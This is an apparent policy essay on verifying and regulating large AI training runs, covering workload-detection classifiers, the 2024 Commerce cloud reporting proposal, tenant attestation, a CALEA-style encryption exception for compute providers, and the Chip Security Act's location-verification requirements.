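In research available in 2024, classifiers (programs that learn to sort examples into categories) had reached 95 percent accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads. Heim and colleagues warned that the task would be harder in real data centres, because researchers had run most of the test jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They also thought even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each error meant wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator.

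Later tests have had better results. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine basic readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, from NVIDIA chips once a second. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. They then spent five rounds disguising training, for example by mixing it with inference, and retraining the classifier on the disguises. In the last round, the evader could study the classifier's inner workings. The retrained classifier detected 43 to 87 percent of disguises of this kind that it had not been trained on. It detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training on several chips at once, which is closer to how developers train large models.

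The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the samples from jobs that were not training. Suppose a provider took one 30-second sample from each of 1,000 jobs, 10 of which were training. It would probably catch all 10 but also flag about 30 others, so three-quarters of its alarms would be false. The provider could try to reduce false alarms by checking only the largest jobs and requiring the same result over many samples, but repeated sampling would not help if the classifier consistently misclassified the same few jobs.

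This method is also vulnerable under confidential computing, because the software that reads the measurements normally runs inside the tenant's protected area, where a dishonest tenant could forge them. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their result depends on tamper-proof readings, and their main results do not cover machines in confidential mode.

A sensor outside the machine avoids the forgery problem, because a chip draws current whether or not its memory is encrypted. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 accelerator and recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work in five-second samples. Their classifier sorted the samples into training, inference and other computation with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training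 was a brief dip in power at each step, when the chip updates the model's weights.

Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The most effective one mixed inference with low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small fraction of a model's weights. A classifier trained on the other three detected it 48 to 88 percent of the time, and at least 98 percent once the researchers added a rule to check for the dip.

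Fitting a probe to every chip in a large data centre would be a major project. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied whether one meter on the building's power supply could be enough to detect training. In a large training run, all the chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Their detector follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, it found at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

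The only disguise that worked was to vary the amount of work in each step drastically, and over a full day the detector still caught at least 87 percent of these runs. In small experiments, developers using this disguise also needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to train an equally good model. Few developers would accept that much extra computing unless they badly needed secrecy. But Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and their detector responds to a rhythm in the work, so other work with a similar rhythm would also set it off.

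A verifier can also start from what the tenant says it is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current of one H200 during permitted work (inference and idling), then flagged anything that looked different. The method caught at least 99.9 percent of samples of training, including disguised ones, without being given any examples of training beforehand. However, if an operator secretly trains a model during the reference recording, the detector may classify later training as normal. Adding 18 samples of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold made the detector miss one kind of hidden training completely.

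Encryption changes how data moves between chips, so all of these methods would need new tests on confidential machines. A sensitive enough meter can also pick up content. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover a model's structure and weights, and others that reconstructed users' text. CALEA had a similar problem because digits dialled after a call connects can reveal content. A compute law could limit the risk by capping how often a meter takes readings. Kimpson and colleagues need only two readings a second for a whole building. Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million a second from one chip, but lost little accuracy when they cut the rate by a factor of 256.

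### What usage data leaves out

Suppose two tenants each rent 10,000 chips for 90 days. One trains a model on text from the web and the other trains a similar model on viral genomes. Their bills, power use and network traffic could be almost identical. A provider could tell that both were probably training large models, but not which one was working with dangerous material or what either planned to do with the result.

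Heim and colleagues concluded that, without direct access to code or data, a provider cannot currently verify details such as which data a tenant used or whether it tested the model for safety. The amount of computing is also only a rough guide to a model's abilities. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, and a short period of further training can give a model a new skill. A compute threshold can therefore identify models that deserve a closer look but cannot establish that they are dangerous.

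### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud providers report some of their foreign customers' training runs. The department based the rule on two executive orders, according to the Federal Register notice reproduced by Justia (2024). Order 13984, from 2021, dealt with verifying foreign customers' identities, and Order 14110, from 2023, added the reports on AI training.

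AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, includes the text of the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). The rule would have given a provider 15 days to report a covered transaction after it occurred or after the provider had "knowledge" of it. Covered transactions were those by or for a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model with capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber activity.

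The report mostly required objective facts, including the customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and completion dates and the type of accelerator. Even for a confidential workload, a provider could have taken nearly all of these from its own records and estimated the rest. It would have needed the customer's help with some security questions, such as how the developer protected its trained weights.

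The hard part was deciding whether to file a report. The definition of a covered model depended on what the model could do, such as finding software vulnerabilities, social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) or spreading disinformation. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, pointed out in *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order* that providers would be responsible for this judgement. A provider without access to a model couldn't test it, and even one with full access would often have had to guess, because the duty to report could arise before training was finished.

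Commerce could have made the judgement easier, because a model would also count as covered if it met technical conditions that the department would publish later. A provider could have used its billing records to apply conditions that specified only a number of operations and a type of hardware, but it would have had to rely on the tenant for scores on tests of hacking ability.

"Knowledge" had the same meaning as in US export controls, where it includes awareness that something is highly probable. The government can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards or wilfully avoids the facts. A provider could reasonably deny avoiding the facts if it sold confidential computing to everyone as a standard product, but it would have a much weaker defence if it switched the feature on for one customer after hearing about that customer's plans.

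Many cases would fall between these two. A provider might see a foreign tenant using 40,000 chips in a steady pattern for three months and never ask what the tenant was doing. Its records would make large-scale training highly probable but would contain nothing about hacking. The government could argue that almost any language model trained at that scale can write a convincing phishing email. If a court accepted this argument, a large enough training run would in practice be sufficient to meet the capability test.

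The penalties would have encouraged providers to report too much. The maximum civil fine was the greater of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, so a $100 million rental could have led to a $200 million fine. A wilful violation could lead to 20 years in prison. A cautious provider would probably have reported every large foreign job, so the government would have received many reports on harmless models.

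AGORA lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The reporting of training runs was meant to carry out Order 14110, but Rahman and Tajdari note that the government rescinded that order in January 2025. The rescission left the older order on customer identity in place.

Commerce has since regulated cloud computing by a different route. In November 2026 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to certain foreign companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop customers getting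 around export restrictions by renting computers in third countries.

The new rule requires licences rather than reports on training runs, but its test is much easier to apply to an encrypted workload. A provider needs to know how much computing it supplies and who owns the customer, but does not have to predict what a model will be able to do.

### Proof supplied by the tenant

A tenant can supply some of the facts that a provider's records lack, and confidential computing could make its statements more believable. The tenant could include an agreed reporting program in its job and use attestation to show that the program was running. The program would observe the work from inside and release only a few approved facts. No such system is in regular use for government reporting, but it might work like this:

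1. The tenant, the provider and the government agree on a program that counts operations and records whether the chips are training or answering queries. An independent auditor reads the source code and publishes the hash of the finished program.
2. The tenant starts its job with the program included, and every machine signs an attestation containing the hash.
3. A verifier compares each attestation with the published hash. The verifier could be a government agency or an independent company that all sides trust.
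4. Each week the program signs a short statement. For the 10,000-chip job above, it might report "training, 2.4 × 10^24 operations".
5. The provider compares the statements with its own records.

The last step is necessary because an attestation covers only the machine that produced it. If each server holds eight accelerators, the job uses 1,250 servers. If only 1,000 of them send attestations, the provider knows that 250 are unaccounted for, even though it can't see what they are doing. It would not know about machines the tenant had rented elsewhere.

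An attestation proves which code started, but not that the code does its job. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) makes this point about services that promise privacy. The hardware can confirm which program a company is running, but someone still has to read the program to learn whether it protects users' data or keeps a copy. A reporting program would need the same scrutiny, and the auditor would also have to confirm that the published source code produces the program with the attested hash.

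A tenant normally controls everything inside its virtual machine, so its other software could also interfere with a program that counts its operations. The auditor could approve all the software in the machine, but developers change their training code constantly and would need new approval each time. Alternatively, the counting program could run in a separate layer that the tenant's code cannot alter. The auditor would then need to inspect much less, and the tenant could keep its training methods secret, but engineers would have to build that layer and show that it is secure.

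With the right program, a tenant could prove more than the size of a job. Heim and colleagues suggest that a tenant could show that a model achieved a certain result on a safety test, or that training did or did not use a particular dataset. For a safety test, the program would record the score with a hash of the model's weights, so that the tenant could not test a harmless model and then release a different one. This would answer part of the question about dangerous capabilities that Commerce wanted providers to judge. It would prove only how the model did on that test, though, and the model may do better when prompted differently.

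Proving a dataset was not used is harder than proving it was. The program can hash every file that enters the training run and compare the hashes with those of forbidden files, but a tenant could defeat the comparison by changing one character in a forbidden file. To catch altered copies, the program would have to look for similar content, and the parties would have to agree on what counts as similar. No program could prove what the tenant intends to do with the finished model.

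Companies already use attestation on a large scale to assure customers of their privacy. Gloria Z describes AI services from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the start-up Tinfoil in which the user's software checks an attestation before it sends any data. The companies also publish logs or otherwise let outsiders inspect the code. Gloria Z argues that regulators could build on these products because AI companies have commercial reasons to make them work. The products, which assure users that nobody is recording their conversations, would need adapting to prove to a regulator that the machine is recording certain facts.

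The technology for AI training is less developed. In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully validated these methods in real use, and that researchers had studied proofs about training less than proofs about finished models. Two years later, Gloria Z still found protection for accelerators less mature than protection for ordinary processors. The largest models do not fit in a single protected area, so a verifier has to check many machines and the connections between them. An alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which can show mathematically that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model, but it would slow inference by several orders of magnitude.

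Gloria Z considers the hardware the biggest problem, because outsiders can do little to check that a chip works as its manufacturer says. A tenant that uses confidential computing to protect its own secrets accepts this risk voluntarily. A government that relied on the same chip for its reports would also have to trust the manufacturer, and anyone who extracted a chip's signing key could send the government false reports that passed every check.

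## An encryption exception written for compute providers

Usage records do not show what data a tenant is training on or what its model will be able to do, so Congress could also require providers to hand over parts of the workload itself. Suppose a law required providers to report the size of every workload above 10^26 operations and, under a court order, to produce a readable copy of specified contents, such as the training data. An exception modelled on CALEA's would limit only the second duty.

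The clause below is an illustration and does not come from any bill. It follows the structure of section 1002(b)(3) of the U.S. Code, with a compute provider in place of the carrier and a workload in place of the communication:

> A compute provider is not responsible for decrypting, or for ensuring the government's ability to decrypt, a workload that a tenant has encrypted, unless the provider supplied the encryption and possesses the information necessary to decrypt the workload.

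A workload usually has several layers of encryption, but the clause treats it as if it had only one. A tenant might encrypt its training data before uploading it, and the provider might then encrypt the disk that stores it. The provider would have the key to the disk but not to the files. The sensible reading is that the provider must remove its own encryption and hand over the files with the tenant's encryption still in place.

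Another difference from telephone calls is that most workloads are readable to the provider while they run. A carrier never has a readable copy of a call between two scramblers, but the provider of an ordinary virtual machine can copy the tenant's decrypted files from memory. Those copies need no decryption, so the exception would not excuse the provider from handing them over. For a running job, the exception therefore matters mainly when the tenant uses confidential computing.

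The table applies the two conditions, as the earlier table did for telephone carriers.

| Arrangement | Did the provider provide the encryption? | Does it possess what is needed to decrypt? | Duty to decrypt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant encrypts its files with its own software and keeps the keys. | No | No | No, but data left readable in memory is outside the exception |
| The provider encrypts stored files and manages the keys. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
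| The provider sells a confidential virtual machine and hosts the tenant's key service. | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| The provider sells a confidential virtual machine, and the tenant runs its own key service. | Yes | No | No |
| A chipmaker controls the signing keys and firmware of that machine. | Yes | No, and it is doubtful that the chipmaker does | No, and the clause does not mention the chipmaker |
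| The provider and the AI developer are one company. | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the law covers a company's own workloads |

### When a provider has "provided" the encryption

Managed storage is the easiest case. Google encrypts all stored customer content by default, and Amazon has automatically encrypted new files in its main storage service since January 2023, according to Lu. A provider that keeps the keys would have to produce readable files whether or not the exception applied, so it does not matter in that case whether automatic encryption counts as encryption by the tenant. The provider would not have to give up the keys. Microsoft, which promises not to give any government its encryption keys, could keep that promise by decrypting the files and handing those over.

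A provider that sells confidential computing has, in ordinary language, provided the encryption, though it might argue that Intel, AMD or NVIDIA did. It advertises the protection and charges for the machine that contains it, just as a carrier does when it sells another company's encrypted handsets. Almost every confidential workload would therefore meet the first condition, and the duty to decrypt would depend on whether the provider possesses the information needed to do so.

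Congress could choose a narrower meaning. New Zealand's *Telecommunications (Interception Capability and Security) Act 2013* requires a network operator to decrypt communications if it provided the encryption, but not if the encryption comes from a publicly available product that someone else supplies, or from one that the operator supplies only as an agent. If a compute law copied these exemptions, a provider renting out NVIDIA's accelerators could argue that NVIDIA supplied the encryption. Google would have a harder time making that argument about its own TPUs.

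### When a provider "possesses" the means to decrypt

A provider that hosts the tenant's key service is a borderline case. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that with such a service, decrypting a model depends on having permission under the service's policy, not on knowing the key. A well-built service never reveals the key. It decrypts data only for recipients the policy allows, in this case only the tenant's protected area.

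A court would probably find that the provider possesses the "information", because the key is on a machine the provider runs and the provider could bypass the policy. In doing so, it would be using an ability it already had, even if it had promised the tenant not to. One could argue that the provider does not possess the information, because its engineers may never be able to see the key.

If the tenant runs the key service itself, neither the provider nor the chipmaker has the model's key. Together they might still be able to get it, because the key service trusts the chipmaker's certificates. They could proceed as follows:

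1. The chipmaker creates a new signing key and certifies it as though it belonged to a genuine chip.
2. The provider starts an unprotected machine, which uses that key to sign a false attestation containing the measurement the tenant expects.
3. The tenant's key service finds a valid certificate and the right measurement, so it sends the model's key.
4. The machine passes the key to the provider.

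If a job uses accelerators, they would also have to forge the accelerator's report. The chipmaker could also change the firmware, the low-level software inside the chip, to copy data out of the protected area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list forged attestations and flaws planted in a vendor's products among the risks of confidential computing, though their concern is thieves and spies rather than courts.

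Being able to do these things probably does not count as possessing the information needed to decrypt. A signing key cannot decrypt a model, but can only help trick the tenant's software into releasing the key that does. The chipmaker would also have to create something new, as would the carrier that could write altered software for its customers' handsets. The government could answer that a company able to get the key by signing one file "can decrypt" the workload, in the House Judiciary Committee's phrase. The government would also have more time to request help, since a training run lasts months while a telephone call lasts minutes.

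But on the government's reading, the possession test would exempt very few companies. Nearly every complex chip has firmware that its manufacturer can update, and every attestation system depends on somebody's signing key. A company could qualify for the exception only by selling hardware whose security flaws nobody could fix.

"Information" can also include knowledge of security flaws, as well as keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack that uses an old version of the protected program with a known flaw. If the tenant forgets to withdraw that version's permission to receive keys, an attacker can run it, exploit the flaw and decrypt the model. A provider that knew about the flaw would literally have information that it could use to decrypt the workload. If that counted as possession, a provider would be legally safer if it didn't look for flaws in its own product.

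A second illustrative clause could settle most of these questions:

> A compute provider possesses the information necessary to decrypt a workload if it can decrypt the workload with keys and tools it already controls, without changing firmware, falsifying an attestation or exploiting a security flaw.

Under this definition, a provider would have a duty to decrypt if it hosted an ordinary key service, but not if it sold confidential machines without holding the keys. Tenants could then tell in advance which arrangement kept their data from the provider. A provider could also easily avoid the duty by letting tenants run their own key services.

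### Whether the duty reaches a chipmaker

The illustrative clause applies only to compute providers. CALEA's section on manufacturers, *Cooperation of equipment manufacturers and providers of telecommunications support services* (section 1005 in the U.S. Code), covers only features "necessary to permit such carriers to comply" with the carriers' own obligations. If a compute law copied both provisions, a provider without keys would have no obligation to decrypt, so the chipmaker would have no obligation to help it.

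A provision copied from section 1005 could still help with usage reports. If the law required providers to report how busy the chips were, a chipmaker might have to supply a counter that the provider could read from outside the protected area. The counter would need careful design. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, accelerators turn off performance counters in confidential mode because an attacker could use them to get around the protection. A counter that reported only a weekly total would reveal much less than one that reported every instruction.

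Naming chipmakers in the encryption clause would change little unless Congress also broadened the meaning of possession, because a chipmaker provides the encryption but has no copy of the tenant's keys. If possession did include control of firmware and signing keys, the duty to decrypt would fall on a handful of manufacturers whose chips are in data centres worldwide. Every tenant, even one that fully trusted its own provider, would then have to worry about what a court might order the chipmaker to do.

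The broad meaning would also treat similar products differently. A provider that designs its own confidential hardware might control the firmware and signing keys, and so have a duty to decrypt. It would have no such duty when it rented out another company's chips. Tenants that wanted secrecy would choose the other company's chips, and the provider would have a reason to give up control over its own.

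### When the provider and the developer are one company

Some of the largest AI developers run their own data centres. The illustrative exception would not help such a company, because it has no tenant and holds its own keys. It is harder to say whether the reporting law would cover the company at all.

CALEA's duties do not apply to equipment that supports private networks. The House Judiciary Committee had banks' networks in mind, such as those connecting cash machines. It said these networks had not caused problems for law enforcement and that investigators could already get the financial information under banking laws. A similar exemption for private data centres would leave out some of the largest training runs and would make sense only if another law already required the developer to disclose the same facts.

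Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company should not be able to avoid oversight by describing its computing as internal or by failing to list itself as a customer. The exception would create another way to avoid oversight, because a company could put its data centres in one subsidiary and its AI researchers in another, with only the researchers' subsidiary holding the keys. The data-centre subsidiary would then be a provider without keys, and the researchers' subsidiary would be its tenant. Congress could prevent this by treating companies under common ownership as one for the possession test.

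### Four ways to write the rule

To see the practical effect of the wording, suppose a developer rents 40,000 accelerators for 90 days to train a model. On the assumptions used earlier, the run would take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, enough to require a usage report. The developer uses confidential computing and runs its own key service. No frontier developer is known to train this way yet, but it would be the hardest case for the law. Halfway through the run, a court orders the provider to produce the training data.

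| Drafting choice | What happens when the order arrives | Effect on the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Copy CALEA | The provider hands over encrypted files and has no duty to do more. | It keeps its protection. |
| Put the duty on anyone who provides the encryption | The provider must decrypt but cannot, so it has broken the law. | It probably loses access to confidential machines without key copies. |
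| Require keys to be kept | Whoever holds the spare key decrypts the files. | It has to trust the key holder and its security. |
| Exempt the provider and make the tenant disclose | The court has to direct its order to the tenant, which decrypts its own files. | It keeps its protection but must reveal what the law asks for. |

Copying CALEA would leave the tenant's encryption intact and give the government little beyond the usage report. Investigators could seek information from the tenant under another law, but the reporting law would not require the tenant to answer.

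The law could instead require whoever provides the encryption to decrypt, whether or not they possess the key. The main rule in New Zealand's Act takes this form, although under another provision an operator need not ensure that an agency can decrypt. The Act does not make clear how that provision fits with a duty to decrypt calls for which the operator never had a key. Under such a duty, a compute provider's safest response would be to keep copies of its tenants' keys or stop selling confidential machines.

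Companies would also try to avoid counting as the provider of the encryption. iTnews' *New Zealand's spying law passes* reported that the file-storage company Mega was considering making its encryption software public, believing this would free it from any duty to decrypt. The Act's wording makes that doubtful, because the product must be available to the public and come from someone other than the operator. But a compute provider could meet both conditions by having tenants get the protective software directly from a chipmaker.

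New Zealand gives operators with fewer than 4,000 customers a lighter duty, but a compute law could not sensibly use the same test, because a provider with a single customer might be hosting the largest training run in the country. Workload size would be a better cut-off.

Requiring providers to keep encryption keys would be the surest way to make tenants' files readable. The law would have to specify which keys, because some exist only inside a chip while a job is running. The long-lived keys that open stored weights and training data would be the most useful to the government. A tenant could defeat the rule by encrypting its files a second time with its own software, unless the law also required the tenant to hand over those keys.

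Key retention would also conflict with the best available security for dangerous models. The two highest security levels in the RAND report that Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite require developers to create the encryption key for the weights inside the protected area and keep it there. A law requiring a copy elsewhere would make that impossible for the models a government would most want to keep from foreign spies. Lu also argues that forcing providers to build decryption tools would be unconstitutional.

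**Making the tenant disclose** has a precedent in financial regulation. American brokers must preserve certain records, and any company that stores those records for them must promise the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to supply copies. That promise became harder to keep once brokers moved to the cloud. The law firm Goodwin (2022) noted that cloud providers often cannot read or produce encrypted records on their servers.

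The SEC changed the rule in October 2022. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that a cloud company can now make a weaker promise, that it will help the SEC get access to the records as far as it is able and will not obstruct access. It can do this only if the broker can reach its records without the cloud company's help. If the broker has to ask the cloud company to decrypt them first, the cloud company must make the original promise.

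The SEC thus set a limit similar to CALEA's possession test, but it still requires the broker to produce the records in a usable format when the cloud company cannot read them. A broker that keeps electronic records must also name a senior executive or an outside company that has access to them and promises to supply them.

Under a similar rule, the developer with 40,000 accelerators would have to name an executive who can decrypt the training data and produce it when the government lawfully asks. The provider would promise not to obstruct this, but it would never need the keys. The developer could hand over the relevant files without exposing its weights.

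The comparison has two problems. Brokers need the regulator's permission to do business, so they have a strong reason to cooperate, whereas a foreign company renting processors may have nothing to lose in the United States once its job is finished. The tenant would also know about the government's request, which is acceptable for routine oversight but not for a secret investigation, and a dishonest tenant could delete or replace the files before producing them. CALEA avoids this problem because a carrier can deliver a suspect's calls without the suspect finding out.

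### Whether the exception would empty the duty

The most serious objection to copying CALEA is that the tenants with the most to hide would choose encryption. Suppose 20 tenants cross the reporting threshold in a year and five of them use confidential computing with their own keys. The government could then use court orders to get readable data from providers for at most 15 tenants. If one of the 20 is secretly building a model for cyberattacks, it is likely to be one of the five with their own keys. In that case, the duty to decrypt would burden honest tenants without reaching the one Congress had in mind.

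Supporters of the exception can reply that usage reports would still list all 20 tenants by name, with the estimated size of their workloads. This fully answers the objection if the law's purpose is to find out who is using very large amounts of computing, but not if its purpose is to learn what the models are for, because the government could not tell from the reports which tenant to worry about.

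The reports could also state which tenants use confidential computing. As long as few large training runs use it, its use would be a reason to look more closely at a tenant. The signal would weaken as more developers adopted the technology, and would be useless once they all had.

Another reply is that large tenants are few and mostly known. With five encrypted workloads a year, an agency could realistically investigate each tenant, which the FBI could never do with every telephone subscriber. It could interview staff, examine public statements and seek a warrant to search the tenant's own offices, where the keys and the plaintext are likely to be.

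This reply only partly answers the objection. Investigators can learn a lot about a well-known developer, but much less about a shell company that rents chips for three months and then disappears. There are also many tenants below the threshold, and Lu points out that some harmful models need little computing. Thousands of ordinary customers might run workloads of that size, too many for an agency to investigate.

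The reply that comes closest to meeting the objection is that providers could refuse to rent very large clusters to tenants that will not disclose what they are doing. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider collect a declaration from any customer seeking enough hardware to train a frontier model, compare it with the pattern of use and follow up when the two do not match. Congress could make the declaration compulsory and require attested statements to support it. A tenant could still use encryption to keep its data from the provider, but it could not rent the cluster without disclosing the facts the law required.

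Such a condition is practical for compute, although it never was for telephones. No government could reasonably ask every subscriber to explain a call before making it, but a tenant that wants 40,000 accelerators already negotiates a contract with the provider, probably over weeks or months, and a declaration would add little work.

A provider can stop a job that is still running, but once the tenant has finished and copied its model elsewhere, the provider has nothing left to withhold. The tenant would therefore have to file its declaration before training began and keep its statements up to date throughout. In the example, an order that arrived after day 90 would come too late for the provider to put pressure on the developer.

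Conditional access still relies on the tenant to state the model's purpose truthfully, which attested statements cannot confirm. Companies with their own data centres do not need anyone's permission to use them, so the law would have to impose the duty to disclose on them directly. A tenant could also rent machines in a country without such a rule.

The condition would also go beyond CALEA's exception by adding a duty to disclose for the largest tenants, much like the SEC's rule for brokers. As under CALEA, the provider would not have to decrypt. If Congress copied only the exception, it would have to rely on the usage reports and the small number of large tenants, and a tenant willing to use encryption could still keep the contents of its workload from the government.

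## A bar on specified designs, written for compute

CALEA's encryption exception settles what a company must decrypt, while its design bar settles who decides how the company's system works. A compute law could state the same duty in two ways:

1. A compute provider must be able to report any training run above 10^26 operations within 15 days of the run reaching that size.
2. A compute provider must install a specified monitoring module in every server and connect it to the government's network.

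The first wording is a performance standard. A provider could comply by estimating the size of each job from its billing records, by metering power, or by making large tenants run an attested program that counts operations. The second wording fixes the equipment, even for a provider whose billing records already give the answer. A bar copied from CALEA might read:

> This Act does not authorise any law enforcement agency or officer to require a compute provider or chipmaker to adopt a specific design of equipment, services, features or system configurations, or to prohibit the adoption of any equipment, service or feature.

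Under this clause an agency could enforce the first wording but could not turn it into the second.

*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) recommended duties of the first kind to the Commerce Department. Providers would verify the identity of any customer above a compute threshold and tell the department every six months how much computing they had sold to each region. Neither duty requires new equipment, because billing records would be enough.

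Heim and Egan also proposed a way to catch customers that split a job among several providers, but it is harder to reconcile with a design bar. The method, private set intersection, uses cryptography to let companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists. It works only if all the providers use compatible software. A design bar would stop an agency from choosing that software, so the providers would have to agree on it themselves, as telephone carriers did with their wiretap standard. If they couldn't agree, each provider could send its list of large customers to the government to be matched, though the customers would lose some privacy.

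An agency could also ask for so much detail that only one design could supply it. If it wanted second-by-second readings from the counters that accelerators turn off in confidential mode, a provider would have to do without that mode or persuade the chipmaker to redesign it.

### Whether an agency could forbid confidential computing

The second half of the bar would stop an agency from forbidding providers to offer confidential computing, even if it made their tenants harder to monitor. It would also stop the agency from making a chipmaker hold back a new version until it contained a counter the government found acceptable.

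The duty to report would still apply. A provider that moved all its machines to confidential mode could at least use its rental records to report an upper limit on the size of a run. If the law required a more exact figure, the provider would have to get it from the tenant or from an attested program.

If neither worked, CALEA's enforcement rules would allow a court order only if compliance was reasonably achievable and the government had no other reasonable means of getting what it needed. Under a compute law, a provider could use the second condition to argue that the government already has another source, because the developer usually has to report its own training run. But the provider's report is meant to check the developer's, so the law would have to say that a developer's own statement does not count as an alternative.

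An agency could still try to ban confidential machines indirectly, by requiring a level of accuracy that none of them could reach. Such a rule formally specifies a result rather than a design, so the design bar would not clearly prevent it. As under CALEA, the provider would have to rely on the requirement that compliance be reasonably achievable.

### The Chip Security Act

The nearest real test of these ideas is the Chip Security Act, a bill about smuggling. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with several members of both parties, including the Democrat Bill Foster. Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The bill concerns where exported AI chips are, not what they compute, and its requirements do not cover chips in American data centres.

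The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026) described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. The Act was not yet law then, and its wording could still change.

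Huizenga had offered a revised text in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Its central requirement is a result. Every covered chip sent abroad must have a security mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted it to a country of concern. The text then lists the mechanisms that could qualify:

- regular audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be
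- regular declarations by an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- location checks in which the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server
- any other mechanism that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that the chip is not in the wrong country

Commerce would choose among these mechanisms. It would have 210 days to tell Congress which ones it planned to propose and a year to finish the rules, and it could set different mechanisms for different regions and companies. It could leave the choice to exporters by accepting any mechanism good enough to detect smuggling, but the text doesn't require it to.

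Commerce's discretion also grew as the bill advanced. The version the committee approved in March, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), required verification "to the maximum extent practicable" and a final rule that "includes" a duty to report chips whose location a company cannot confirm. Under the June text, verification need only be consistent with Commerce's own recommendations, and the rule "may include" that duty.

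A location check works by timing a signal. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner without moving the chip or stealing its signing key. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

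In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relayed his account from an interview in MIT Technology Review.

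NVIDIA's later conduct supports Foster's account. On November 30, the company said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software uses data from the servers and the timing of their communications to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It already covers more than 100,000 processors. NVIDIA gave no date for the new requirement.

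In this case the manufacturer chose the method and imposed it on its customers. A design bar would not prevent that, because it restrains only the government. Commerce would still be setting a performance standard if it accepted Fleet Intelligence as one way to comply with the Chip Security Act, but it would be setting a design if it ordered every chipmaker to use that program. If a rule required signal-based location checks but let each company write its own software, a court could reasonably decide it either way.

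### Remote disabling and limits on use

Some proposals would let the government or the manufacturer not only locate a chip but also disable it remotely with a "kill switch" or use geofencing to stop it working outside a permitted area. The June text provides that nothing in it "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require either feature, or to require physical changes to a chip for location checks.

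This is weaker than CALEA's design bar, which withholds the power to require a design. The Chip Security Act would only avoid directing Commerce to require kill switches, so Commerce could argue that it was free to require them. The bill would also order Commerce to study ways to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, and let it require improved mechanisms afterwards. A court might well reject Commerce's argument, since Congress would hardly have singled out kill switches if it were willing to let Commerce require them. But the sponsors could remove the doubt by changing "direct" to "authorize".

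A remote-disabling requirement can also specify only a result, such as "the seller must be able to stop a smuggled chip working within a day". An engineer could meet this with a hidden circuit, or with a chip that stops unless it receives a fresh licence every day. Either way, somebody other than the owner would be able to stop the chip. A design bar would let the manufacturer choose between these methods, but it would not protect a manufacturer that wanted to leave the function out.

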